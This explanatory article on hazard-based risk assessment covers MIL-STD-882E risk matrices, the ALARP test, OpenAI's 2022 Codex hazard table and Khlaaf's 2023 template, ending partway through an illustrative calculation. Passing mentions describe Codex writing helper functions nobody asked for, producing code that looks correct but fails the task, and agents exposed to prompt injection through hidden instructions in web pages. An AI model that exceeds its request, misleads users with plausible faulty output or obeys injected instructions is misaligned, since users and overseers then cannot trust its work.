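# Hazard-based risk assessment for AI systems

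## What a hazard-based risk assessment records

A hazard-based risk assessment lists the ways a system could cause harm and analyses each one in writing. For each hazard, the assessors record what could cause it, who or what it would harm, how severe the harm would be and how often they expect it to occur. They then choose countermeasures and rate the risk again. The result is usually a table with one row per hazard, which health services call a hazard log. The practice came to AI from other fields. Armed forces use it to assess weapons, and regulators use it to assess workplaces and household goods. In 2022, OpenAI applied a version of it to Codex, its model for writing computer code. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) then offered a template for AI systems in general.

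### One hazard from start to finish

The example of drain cleaner shows every part of an entry in a hazard-based risk assessment. It comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), a set of guidelines for officials who judge whether consumer products are dangerous. The sodium hydroxide in drain cleaner is very corrosive, so it can clear a blocked pipe but also burn skin or blind someone.

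In a bottle of corrosive liquid, the liquid is the *hazard*, a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. It is present even in bottles that never hurt anyone. A *trigger event* turns the hazard into an injury, such as the liquid splashing while somebody pours it. The *asset* is the thing of value at stake, here the user's eyesight; for an office computer system it might be data, equipment or money. The *harm* is permanent blindness. *Severity* ranks how bad the harm would be and *likelihood* ranks how often to expect it; together they make up the *risk*. Gloves and protective glasses are *mitigations*, measures that lower the severity or the likelihood. The risk that remains once the user has put them on is the *residual risk*.

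*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which many people use interchangeably. In the guide, water on a staircase is a hazard, while a risk is the likelihood that a hazard causes damage, together with a measure of that damage. Safety glasses reduce the risk from drain cleaner, but the hazard is unchanged because the liquid is still as corrosive.

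The EU's current product-safety rules, which EUR-Lex published in December 2024, turn this chain into arithmetic. Officials describe a harm scenario in steps (five at most), give each step a probability, and multiply. Take some invented figures for the drain cleaner. The chance that it splashes at some point in the bottle's life is 1 in 100; that the splash reaches eye level, 1 in 20; that the user has no glasses on, 1 in 2; that the damage is permanent, 1 in 10. Then

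1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/40,000.

Blindness falls in the worst of the EU's four severity levels, where a probability of 1 in 40,000 counts as a "high" risk. If the maker packs safety glasses with every bottle and the share of users who don't wear them drops from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, the severity level stays the same, but the probability of blindness falls to 1 in 400,000 and the risk rating drops to "medium".

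The result is sensitive to guesses. An assessor who put the second step at 1 in 4 would have calculated a probability of 1 in 8,000 before any mitigation, which is "serious", the top level on the EU grid. The European Commission recommends repeating the calculation with a higher and a lower value for each uncertain figure. Each extra step also multiplies the probability by another fraction, which makes the risk look smaller. The rules on EUR-Lex require officials to describe the shortest path to harm.

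### The procedure

The US Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) divides the work into eight elements. Other versions of the process group them differently but follow much the same order.

Assessors first define which system, uses, people and surroundings the assessment covers. They cannot list every hazard, and HSE only requires employers to consider those that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, taking into account foreseeable behaviour and events.

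Assessors then identify hazards by examining the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the system, and the record of similar systems. The European Commission warns them not to assume that a lack of accidents means the risk is low, partly because the product may have changed since the statistics were collected.

The assessor next records the first risk rating, which many sources call initial risk. Department of Defense rules treat it as a fixed baseline so that later readers can see how far the rating moved. When a product has several hazards, the EU uses the highest single risk as the product's risk. A hammer with a weak head and a weak grip has two entries, and the higher of the two risks is the hammer's risk. The EU does not add the risks together because an assessor could easily write hundreds of scenarios, and each one would raise the total.

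Choosing mitigations follows a ranking in MIL-STD-882E, from most to least effective:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that the harm is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence of events.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The glasses in the drain-cleaner example belong to the lowest-ranked group of mitigations. The Department of Defense advises against using that group alone for hazards in the two worst severity categories. Mitigations can also move a danger elsewhere. An extractor fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them at the neighbours, in which case HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the fan's benefit.

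After that the assessors rate the hazard again. This second rating is a forecast until someone checks that the measures work. MIL-STD-882E uses *target risk* for the level that the programme manager plans to reach. It treats this separately from the evidence that the measures work, which has to come from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

Somebody with authority must then accept the remaining risk, or refuse it and send the design back. A Pentagon policy of March 2007 requires this decision before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, the 2012 edition dropped the older term "residual mishap risk" because of that change. The term referred to the risk left after every mitigation was in place or exhausted, but people may face a hazard long before then, during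 a test.

Monitoring continues as long as the system is in use. Accident reports and user feedback may reveal a new hazard or show that an earlier rating was wrong, and the revised risk must then be accepted again.

The European Commission acknowledges that two assessors may still reach different conclusions from different data or experience. It argues for writing out every step because colleagues can then find the exact point at which they differ.

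### The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E

The AI versions take their rating scheme from this standard but use some different terms. In the standard, the harmful event is a "mishap", whatever triggers the hazard is a "causal factor", and the pair of severity and likelihood, such as 2B, is a "risk assessment code". Khlaaf and others call that pair a *hazard risk index*.

Severity has four categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria in the row.

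| Severity category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
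| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Likelihood is rated from A to E. A sixth level, F, is for hazards that the designers have removed. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. The *risk matrix* assigns one of four risk levels to each combination of severity and likelihood.

| Likelihood level | Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
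|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numerical bands are in an appendix for guidance only. The binding definitions are verbal, such as "will occur several times in the life of an item" for level B. The bands are also uneven. Level D covers a thousandfold range, so hazards at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 get the same letter. This wide band was already in the previous edition. According to another NDIA presentation, a committee set the numbers, had too few levels to move by one factor of ten at a time, and took one in a million from munitions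 work because it "seemed unapproachable".

A probability also needs a denominator, such as one item's lifetime, a flight hour or a mile driven. If each of 10,000 vehicles has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal fault over its life, the fault is Remote for a single vehicle, but the expected number of fatal faults across the fleet is five.

The risk level determines whose consent a programme needs. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of official for each level to DoDI 5000.02, a separate Pentagon instruction on acquisition. Only Serious and High risks also need formal concurrence from a *user representative*, a command or agency that represents the people who will use the system, before the official accepts them. The representative must be as senior as the official. No cell of the matrix amounts to a ban, since an official with enough authority may accept even a High risk. OpenAI's Codex analysis rewrote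 both the severity categories and the decisions attached to the cells.

The 2012 edition is still in force in amended form. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. That amendment added civilian protection to safety reviews of future weapons. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. As of October 2024, the department had not decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government.

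According to the Department of Defense, assessors of software cannot rely solely on the matrix's severity and probability ratings, because past data do not yield a failure rate for a program as they do for a mechanical part. They instead rate how much control the software has, on a five-step scale from autonomous to no safety impact, and combine that rating with severity to get an index, which determines how much checking is required. Autonomous software that could kill someone requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the developers skip any of that work, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Under the standard, missing evidence therefore counts against a system. This is relevant to AI, where Khlaaf regards estimating failure probabilities as an open problem.

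### "As low as reasonably practicable"

A matrix sorts risks but does not show whether the people responsible should have done more. British employers face that question because they must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this duty to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Risk specialists prefer the term "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, but inspectors apply the same test under either name.

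The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to leave a measure out.

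This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A machine guard that costs £200,000 and prevents injuries valued at £100,000 fails the ordinary test, yet an inspector might still require it. HSE illustrates the extremes with a sum of £1 million, which is obviously too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees but worth spending to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. There is no formula for cases in between. The greater the risk, the further the cost may exceed the benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate. Whether the firm can afford the measure is irrelevant, and if several options pass the test, HSE expects the one with the lowest residual risk.

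Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice instead of doing this weighing from scratch. A new technology may have no good practice of its own, in which case the employer follows whatever good practice does apply and then makes the case for or against each further measure. ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE accepts that a properly controlled risk will sometimes still cause harm.

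The two systems can lead to different decisions about the same hazard. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme reduces risk within its limits of cost, schedule and performance, and an official may then accept a Medium rating. A British employer with the same rating has not met its duty if it could still install a cheap, effective guard. Khlaaf's template combines a military-style index with the British standard, since its stated aim is confidence that an AI system's safety risks have been dealt with so far as is reasonably practicable.

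### Risk management, and another meaning of "hazard"

A risk assessment covers a system, while *risk management* is the continuous process by which an organisation finds and handles all the risks it faces. A company can manage risk thoroughly and still have no table of hazards for the product it is about to release. Khlaaf treats assessment as one component of risk management and complains that people often conflate the two. The terms are indeed used loosely in AI policy. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 "risk assessment frameworks", and the first on its list is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

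The meaning of "hazard" varies between fields. In system-theoretic process analysis, a method for studying unsafe control, a hazard is a state of the whole system. Disaster researchers use the word for one of three components of risk, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this scheme to AI. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, often including its probability and magnitude. *Exposure* is the people and buildings within reach, and *vulnerability* is how susceptible they are to harm, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. There is no risk if any of the three is absent, but a minor hazard can produce a large risk when exposure is high.

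The practical gain is a wider choice of remedies. Nobody can stop an eruption, but a government can refuse building permits near the crater. Engineers who find cracks in a bridge can close it, which immediately reduces exposure even though the cracks remain. In a hazard table, assessors would list the closure under mitigations and record its effect as a lower likelihood of harm.

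## The hazard table OpenAI made for Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A user typed a description or the start of a program, and Codex continued it. Programmers used it through Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes how OpenAI assessed the hazards of that API. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it with four people from OpenAI: Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage.

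The paper prints a simplified sample of three rows from the hazard table because the full list of hazards was too long. Readers can check the reasoning in each row. The table does not record what happened after release, so it shows how the method works but not whether the method prevented harm.

### Testing the model before rating it

Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they rated any hazard. An engineer assessing a car's brakes already knows what brakes do and how they tend to fail, but nobody knew this about a language model that writes code.

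Khlaaf and colleagues first needed a way to measure Codex's ability. Existing measures examined the finished code. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program. The count helps predict bugs, but it is a poor guide to skill because it also depends on the task. Khlaaf and colleagues instead graded the difficulty of the request. A low-level request spells out one function in detail. A high-level request gives only the purpose of a system, such as the requirements for an aircraft, and leaves the programmer to work out the parts. The requests also required different kinds of reasoning.

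| Ability | Result for Codex |
|---|---|
| Tracking variables that depend on each other | Encouraging with two or three variables, poor with four or more |
| Obeying rules over time, such as never dividing by zero | Fairly good on short requests, failed on complex and unusual ones |
| Coordinating processes that run at the same time | No correct solutions |
| Generating random numbers and machine-learning code | Good on small tasks, and useful standard code for building models |
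| Planning a program with several modules | Struggled; worked best on a single function or module |
| Controlling what secret information a program reveals | Could not write the building blocks |

These results are an expert's judgments and include no scores. A single word in the request often decided whether the code was correct, and Khlaaf and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to say with certainty how proficient Codex was. In a summary of *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Khlaaf (2022) says that both the tests and the risk assessment are limited by their need for a human expert to interpret the model's output.

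The assessors then used the test results to rate the likelihood of each hazard. They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they judged which of the five levels in MIL-STD-882E, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), fitted best. A model that cannot plan a program with several modules is unlikely to write the control software for a missile, so they rated that hazard E.

Of the three rows, only the missile example gives a capability result as the reason for its rating. The evidence for the other two, on buggy code and biased code, is in an earlier paper that Khlaaf also co-wrote, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all faulty. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples,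 and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code anyway helped only a little.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex for bias by giving it the first line of a function called "gender" or "race" and having it complete the function. The gender functions often allowed only two values. Many of the race functions sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, in several cases just "white", "black" or "none".

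Both experiments show that Codex produces the bad output when a tester supplies the trigger, but not how often real users supply it or how often the resulting code hurts someone. The table also doesn't specify whether level B applies per request, per user or per year. B may be right, but readers can't check it. *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the US Department of Defense's military standard, requires analysts to document their reasons for each probability.

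### Six places to look for hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues searched for hazards under six headings, which they call hazard sources.

| Hazard source | What it covers | A hazard they found |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Uses in health, employment, politics, government and safety-critical systems | Code that treats some groups of people worse than others |
| Alignment | Whether the model does what the user intends | Suggestions that look correct but do not do the task, which can mislead novices |
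| System design and implementation | Interface, documentation, requirements, data and validation | Developers trust the output too much and miss safety-relevant details |
| Regulatory and legal oversight | Intellectual property, export control and privacy | Unclear liability when Codex reproduces licensed code |
| Defence and security | No further detail given | Suggestions of vulnerable code, listed under applications |
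| Economic and environmental impacts | Jobs, inequality and energy use | Loss of some software jobs |

The list is broad and helped the assessors find hazards that a test of code quality would miss, such as export rules for foreign products with at least 25% controlled American content. It is less useful for finding hazards within each heading. A year later, Khlaaf herself criticised the sources as too general for a systematic search.

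### Losses and severity

The severity criteria in MIL-STD-882E do not fit a program that quietly marks down job applicants from one ethnic group. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore defined four *losses* that a language model's output could cause:

1. Direct harm covers injury to body or mind, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, violations of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. Abusive text that makes someone suffer is an example.
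2. Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation means that the output is a significant cause of somebody harming themselves or others, or joining an extremist group. A therapy chatbot might endorse a patient's violent thoughts.
3. Discriminatory harm means that the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group, for instance when software screens loan applicants unfairly and the managers who use it cannot tell.
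4. Consequential error means that the output leads people or institutions into mistakes that make lives worse. A tool that claims to detect criminals from their faces would count, whereas a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not.

They then worked these losses into the military severity scale. The dollar thresholds disappeared, and the two lower categories became "Major" and "Minor".

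| Severity category | Criteria in the Codex analysis |
|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or significant and irreversible environmental damage |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; significant but reversible environmental damage |
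| 3 Major | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people; moderate and reversible environmental damage |
| 4 Minor | Injury or consequential error without long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

Category 1, the most severe, includes "direct harm" without any minimum, and the definition of direct harm includes emotional injury. Read literally, the table puts one abusive message that upsets one person in the same category as a death. Discrimination, by contrast, must be severe enough to put several people in hospital to reach even category 2. An assessor can avoid the hospital requirement by treating biased software as a consequential error that affects many people, but two assessors who read the table differently could easily rate the same hazard a category apart. In her 2023 template, Khlaaf replaced the hospital requirement with physical or mental injuries to multiple people.

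### From rating to decision

Each of the 20 possible hazard risk indices, such as 2B, falls into one of four decision bands.

| Band | Decision | Hazard risk indices |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable | Upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with review | Management reviews the risk | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
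| Acceptable | No review needed | 4C, 4D, 4E |

Khlaaf and colleagues cite the 2012 standard, but these bands match a sample matrix in the 1993 edition cell for cell. The US Department of Defense offered that matrix as an example that would not suit every programme. OpenAI's top band amounts to a ban, and no cell of the 2012 matrix does.

OpenAI also changed who decides whether to accept an undesirable risk. In the 1993 version, the "managing activity" decides, and for a weapon that is normally the part of the Defense Department buying it. The contractor that built the weapon cannot accept the risk on the customer's behalf. In OpenAI's version, upper management decides, which suggests that the company selling the model also decides whether its risks are tolerable.

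### Three hazards, column by column

The published table has eight columns. They appear here as rows, with one column per hazard.

| Column | Weapons and other safety-critical systems | Biased code | Buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | Applications: safety-critical systems | Applications: all uses | Alignment |
| Hazard | States or others gain unchecked ability to build safety-critical systems | Codex writes code that unfairly harms or benefits certain groups | Codex writes faulty code when the prompt contains faults, even subtle ones |
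| Trigger event | Someone describes an aerospace or weapons system in general terms and Codex writes part of it | Someone uses Codex to write code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | A programmer asks Copilot to improve code that contains a bug, and it adds more defects |
| Effects | Malicious groups build such systems more easily, and civilians and soldiers die or suffer harm | An application misgenders people; stereotypes about marginalised groups get worse | Vulnerable software exposes its users' data and security |
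| Rating before mitigation | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Mitigations | Rate limiting; limits on nested and helper functions | Usage policies; blocked completions; documentation; better selection of training data | Tools that scan code for faults; training against malicious suggestions; documentation |
| Rating after mitigation | 3E | 2C | 2C |
| Verification | Continuous testing of Codex's capabilities | Red teaming; continuous testing of capabilities | Red teaming; human evaluation |

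The table has no column for the asset, so a reader has to find it under the effects. The asset is lives in the weapons row, fair treatment in the bias row, and data and privacy in the bug row.

The mitigations come from a longer list in the paper, which Khlaaf and colleagues divide into steps developers could take at once and long-term projects, such as removing code for surveillance tools from the training data. They recommend using the ALARP test to choose between measures.

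### The weapons hazard and rate limiting

A *rate limit* caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, or how many answers each request returns. Khlaaf and colleagues consider it a primary tool for reducing risk until developers are confident they have dealt with the other hazards. In the weapons row, they combine it with a limit on helper functions, the small routines programmers use to build larger programs.

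Both measures should make it harder to build a weapon's software with Codex, which would reduce the likelihood of harm. In the table, however, likelihood stays at E and severity drops two categories, from Catastrophic to Major (category 3), which means injury to a few people. If a hostile group did finish a missile using guidance code that Codex helped write, a rate limit on Codex would not reduce the damage the missile could do.

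The paper does not explain this entry, which can be read in two ways. The assessors may have been rating only Codex's own contribution to the harm. With the limits in place, a user might get only scattered fragments of code, and less harm could fairly be attributed to those fragments. Alternatively, the assessors may have believed that the measures helped but could show this only by lowering the severity, because E is the lowest likelihood level in the Codex scheme.

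Both 1E and 3E fall in the band "acceptable with management review", so the decision in 2022 was the same with or without the two measures. The 2012 military matrix also puts both cells at the same level, Medium.

Whether such limits work has to be measured. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company had earlier capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long articles of disinformation. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. That case involved length caps and disinformation rather than rate limits and missile software, but it shows how a sensible-sounding restriction can miss the way people actually misuse a model. Chen and colleagues also warned that, for malware, rate limits and monitoring may not keep up as models improve. With the same hundred requests a day, a user can get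 much more from a model that can write a whole program in one answer.

### Biased and buggy code

For these two hazards, the severity stays at 2 and the likelihood drops from B to C. At least the direction is right, since blocking some biased completions reduces how many reach an application but doesn't make the rest less harmful.

To reduce bias, Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that Codex should not complete "f" to "female", since the programmer may have meant something else, but might do so once the user has typed "fem". Usage policies and documentation are weaker measures because they only work if people read and follow them. Both belong to the military standard's lowest-ranked group of mitigations, so they should not be the only measures against a category 2 hazard. Here they are combined with blocked completions and better training data.

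The mitigations for buggy code match the hazard less closely. Training Codex not to make malicious suggestions does little to stop it from imitating programmers' honest mistakes. Scanning tools help more, but Chen and colleagues found that they are good at detecting simple vulnerabilities that a rule can describe and poor at detecting those that depend on the program's purpose, such as letting the wrong person approve a payment. The bugs in their own experiment were also hard to notice, because the code usually ran without an error but gave a wrong answer.

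None of this explains why the reduction is exactly one level. In the standard's numerical guide, moving from B to C is typically a roughly tenfold reduction. Chen and colleagues tested Codex's unfiltered output for bias, and repeating the tests with the filters on would have given a before-and-after comparison, but Khlaaf and colleagues do not offer one. They write that how much each mitigation lowers the index is "still an open question", which developers must settle by evaluating the measures over time, but they are confident that the measures will reduce even the highest risks.

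But how much a mitigation reduces the risk matters more here than whether it reduces it at all. At 2B, operations must stop, while at 2C, upper management may accept the risk and continue. A mitigation that halved the frequency of biased code would be a real improvement but might still leave the hazard at 2B. The change from B to C, which decides whether the product may operate, is therefore the least supported entry in both rows.

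Even the bias hazard's rating before mitigation is uncertain. In an informal example in 2023, Khlaaf rated its likelihood Occasional, which makes the hazard 2C. Her example defines Occasional as anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which covers both level B and level C of the military standard. On her scale, a tenfold reduction in likelihood might not change the letter.

The assessors also added a note to the 2B for bias that the distribution of the harm matters, as well as its severity and likelihood. An error that falls on one person in a hundred at random is different from one that always falls on the same minority. The index does not record this difference. The Codex table has only the note, whereas the 1993 standard adds a separate judgement of "risk impact", which distinguishes hazards with the same index by their social, economic and political consequences.

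### Verifying the mitigations

The last column lists how the developers will check that the mitigations work. *Red teaming* means trying to provoke harmful output. In human evaluation, people judge the model's answers, in this case by whether the model did what the user wanted. If the mitigations fail these checks, somebody has to change the post-mitigation rating.

As published, though, the column lists activities without results, pass marks, dates or the people responsible. A useful entry for the bias row, with an invented threshold, might read: "Repeat the gender and race prompts each month with filters on; return the rating to 2B if more than 2% of completions are biased." The 1993 standard requires the hazard log to name the people who will act on each hazard and to carry the signature of whoever accepts the risk. OpenAI may have kept such details in its internal version.

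The check in the weapons row does not test the mitigations listed beside it. Continuous testing of Codex's capabilities would show whether the model had learned to plan large programs, and so whether level E was still justified. But the results would be the same with or without a rate limit on the API. To test the rate limit, somebody would have to try to build a large system through the restricted API and see how far they got.

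### How a rating expires

Weapons received a 1E rating because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks at the time. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that it was "currently" incapable of more and that the risk might grow as the model advanced. They had seen a hint of this when Codex wrote small helper functions that nobody had asked for.

That limit no longer applies, because coding models in 2026 can plan and build programs with many modules, and run and correct their own work. "Codex" is now the name of one such agent. OpenAI's view of a related hazard has changed accordingly. In 2021, Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. Fortune (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI believed capable enough to meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm.

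Losing the reason for an E does not by itself supply a new letter. The following re-rating is an illustration with invented figures, and it uses the step-by-step method from the drain-cleaner example. It covers one year in which the model is on sale. The chance that a hostile group seriously tries to write weapons software with it is 1 in 2. In 2022, the chance that the model delivers software that works as a complete system is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the group obtains everything else it needs, including materials, hardware and somewhere to test, is 1 in 100, and the chance that the weapon then kills people is 1 in 10:

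1/2 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/20,000,000.

That is well inside level E. For a model of 2026, suppose that the second figure rises to 1 in 2 and the others stay the same:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/4,000.

The hazard is now 1D, "undesirable", and needs a decision from upper management. If the chance of obtaining the other parts were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the result would be 1 in 800, which is 1C, "unacceptable". The company would then have to stop. This calculation probably overstates the model's contribution, since some of these groups could have hired programmers instead. But the hazard moves out of its original risk band under either assumption, even though its description is unchanged.

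The odd severity reduction made no difference in 2022, but it also matters in 2026. If an assessor copied it from the old table, 1D would become 3D, which is "acceptable with management review", and the company would no longer need a decision by upper management. One of the two measures behind the reduction would no longer be practical either, because an agent that may not write helper functions cannot do the work that people buy it for.

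A developer therefore needs a rule for when to reassess a hazard in the table. The 1993 standard suggests that hazards rated 1E may not need tracking. That is reasonable for a bolt, which won't get stronger, but risky for a model that its maker keeps improving. A better precedent in the same standard is a requirement, used in some contracts, that a contractor phone the customer's safety representative within one working day of finding that a hazard's severity or probability has changed by one level. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to record each rating with the test result that supports it, for example "E, as long as the model fails at programs with several modules", and to repeat the test before each release.

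New abilities can also create hazards that need new rows in the table. The 2022 analysis concerned a model that returned text for a person to review. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.3-Codex give the agent internet access, with a list of permitted or forbidden sites for each project. The company warns that this access can lead to leaked passwords and to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. None of the three published rows covers prompt injection.

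## A template that adds the setting, the people and the assets

Codex wrote code, so the assessors at OpenAI knew what kind of output to assess. A general-purpose model may summarise a lease or answer a question about chest pain, and those uses have few hazards in common. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks as a whole. She writes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate.

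Khlaaf's template starts by defining the setting. She published it in March 2023 through the security company Trail of Bits. It appeared on the preprint site arXiv only in June 2026, unchanged, so the models it mentions are those of 2023, such as GPT-3 and Bard. She prefers her approach to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component can fail, and to the threat modelling and red teaming that AI developers have borrowed from security.

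### The operational design domain

An *operational design domain* (ODD) states the conditions under which a system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but dangerous on a city street or in snow, so its makers state which roads and weather they designed it for, and assessors look for hazards within those limits. Road types and weather don't help much in describing a chatbot, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories of her own.

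| Category | What the assessor states | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | 17 | Human health, law, finance, journalism, defence |
| Users | Who uses, owns, trains or checks the system, and whose data or lives it affects | 16 | End user, data labeller, model subject |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the hazard arises or spreads | 17 | Training data, source code, sensors, user interface |
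| Protected characteristics | Which groups the hazard may hit hardest | 19 | Age, caste, disability, race, migration status |
| Assets | What the organisation stands to lose | 7 | Data, money |

The counts are for the most detailed options in each list. Khlaaf calls the lists a baseline and expects organisations to add to them.

The seven assets are computing power, data, tooling, the components of the AI system, human resources, money and physical property. Khlaaf wants the organisation to consider the confidentiality, privacy, integrity and availability of each asset. The list covers only the organisation's own assets, so it leaves out members of the public such as patients and passengers. The assessor can put an employee's health under human resources, but for a member of the public has to rely on the column for effects or add an eighth asset, life and health.

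The list of users is more careful, especially about the *human in the loop*, a person a company assigns to check or correct an AI system. Khlaaf criticizes companies for using such people to shift accountability, and to claim that a system already reflects human values and needs no further safety measures. Her template therefore offers nine roles, from a typology by three legal scholars. Someone in a "resilience" role can step in when the system fails, for instance when a program misreads a patient's scan. A "warm body" role mainly preserves a human job, so the person in it probably wouldn't prevent harm from such an error.

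### Thirteen columns and three examples

The template has thirteen columns. It adds an ID and the five categories to the Codex table and drops the column for verifying mitigations. Khlaaf illustrates the columns with three hazards from different fields. Her columns appear here as rows.

| Column | Skin-cancer classifier | Speed limit | Data labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | H1 | Not given | Not given |
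| Hazard source | System design: model training | System implementation | Human rights |
| Hazard description | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people | The value "not a number" reaches the speed limit in a driverless car's planning software | Toxic data or inputs promote hate crimes against people of the labeller's gender identity |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | An imprecise calculation produces "not a number" | The labeller works with the material to train a model |
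| Application | Human health | Automotive and transportation | Marketing, advertising and microtargeting |
| Users | End user | Model user | Human in the loop: fine-tuning and corrective |
| Vector | Training data | Source code | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Race | Not applicable | Gender identity |
| Assets | Data | AI system components | Human resources |
| Potential effects | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign | Uncontrolled acceleration, injury or death | Distress, grief and possibly long-term mental illness |
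| Hazard risk index (HRI) | 2B | Not given | Not given |
| Recommended mitigations | Blank | Not given | Not given |
| HRI after mitigation | Blank | Not given | Not given |

Software stores the value "not a number" when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. If a speed limit takes this value, no speed counts as above it, so a rule to brake above the limit never takes effect. Khlaaf cites research in which an error of this kind caused uncontrolled acceleration. The fault is in ordinary code around the model, so testing the model alone would not find it.

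The labeller's row shows the clearest benefit of adding people to the table, because it covers a harm that happens before there is a product to sell. OpenAI's analysis of Codex defined all four of its losses in terms of information that the API creates or provides, so it had no obvious place for someone who falls ill while preparing the training data.

The asset column is less successful. The row about a missed cancer lists "data" as the asset, although the patient may die, and the row about a runaway car lists the components of the AI system.

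### Completing the skin-cancer row

Only the classifier has a rating, and Khlaaf doesn't explain its severity (2) or its likelihood (B). She says estimating likelihood is outside the scope of her paper, so the B has no support. The 2 is also doubtful, because a missed skin cancer can kill and her severity scale puts death in category 1.

Khlaaf also doesn't say what a rating of 2B obliges anyone to do. In the Codex analysis it meant stopping operations, but the 2023 template reprints the grid of indices without the decisions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies should not make those decisions and that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is tolerable. The paper follows the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people and thought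 that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk.

The following completion of the row is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. A family doctor photographs suspicious moles and sends the patient to a specialist if the classifier flags one. A useful denominator for the likelihood is patients with dark skin who do have skin cancer. Before mitigation, the classifier misses 3 in 10 of their cancers. Usually the doctor is worried enough to refer the patient anyway, but 1 in 4 of the misses leads to late treatment:

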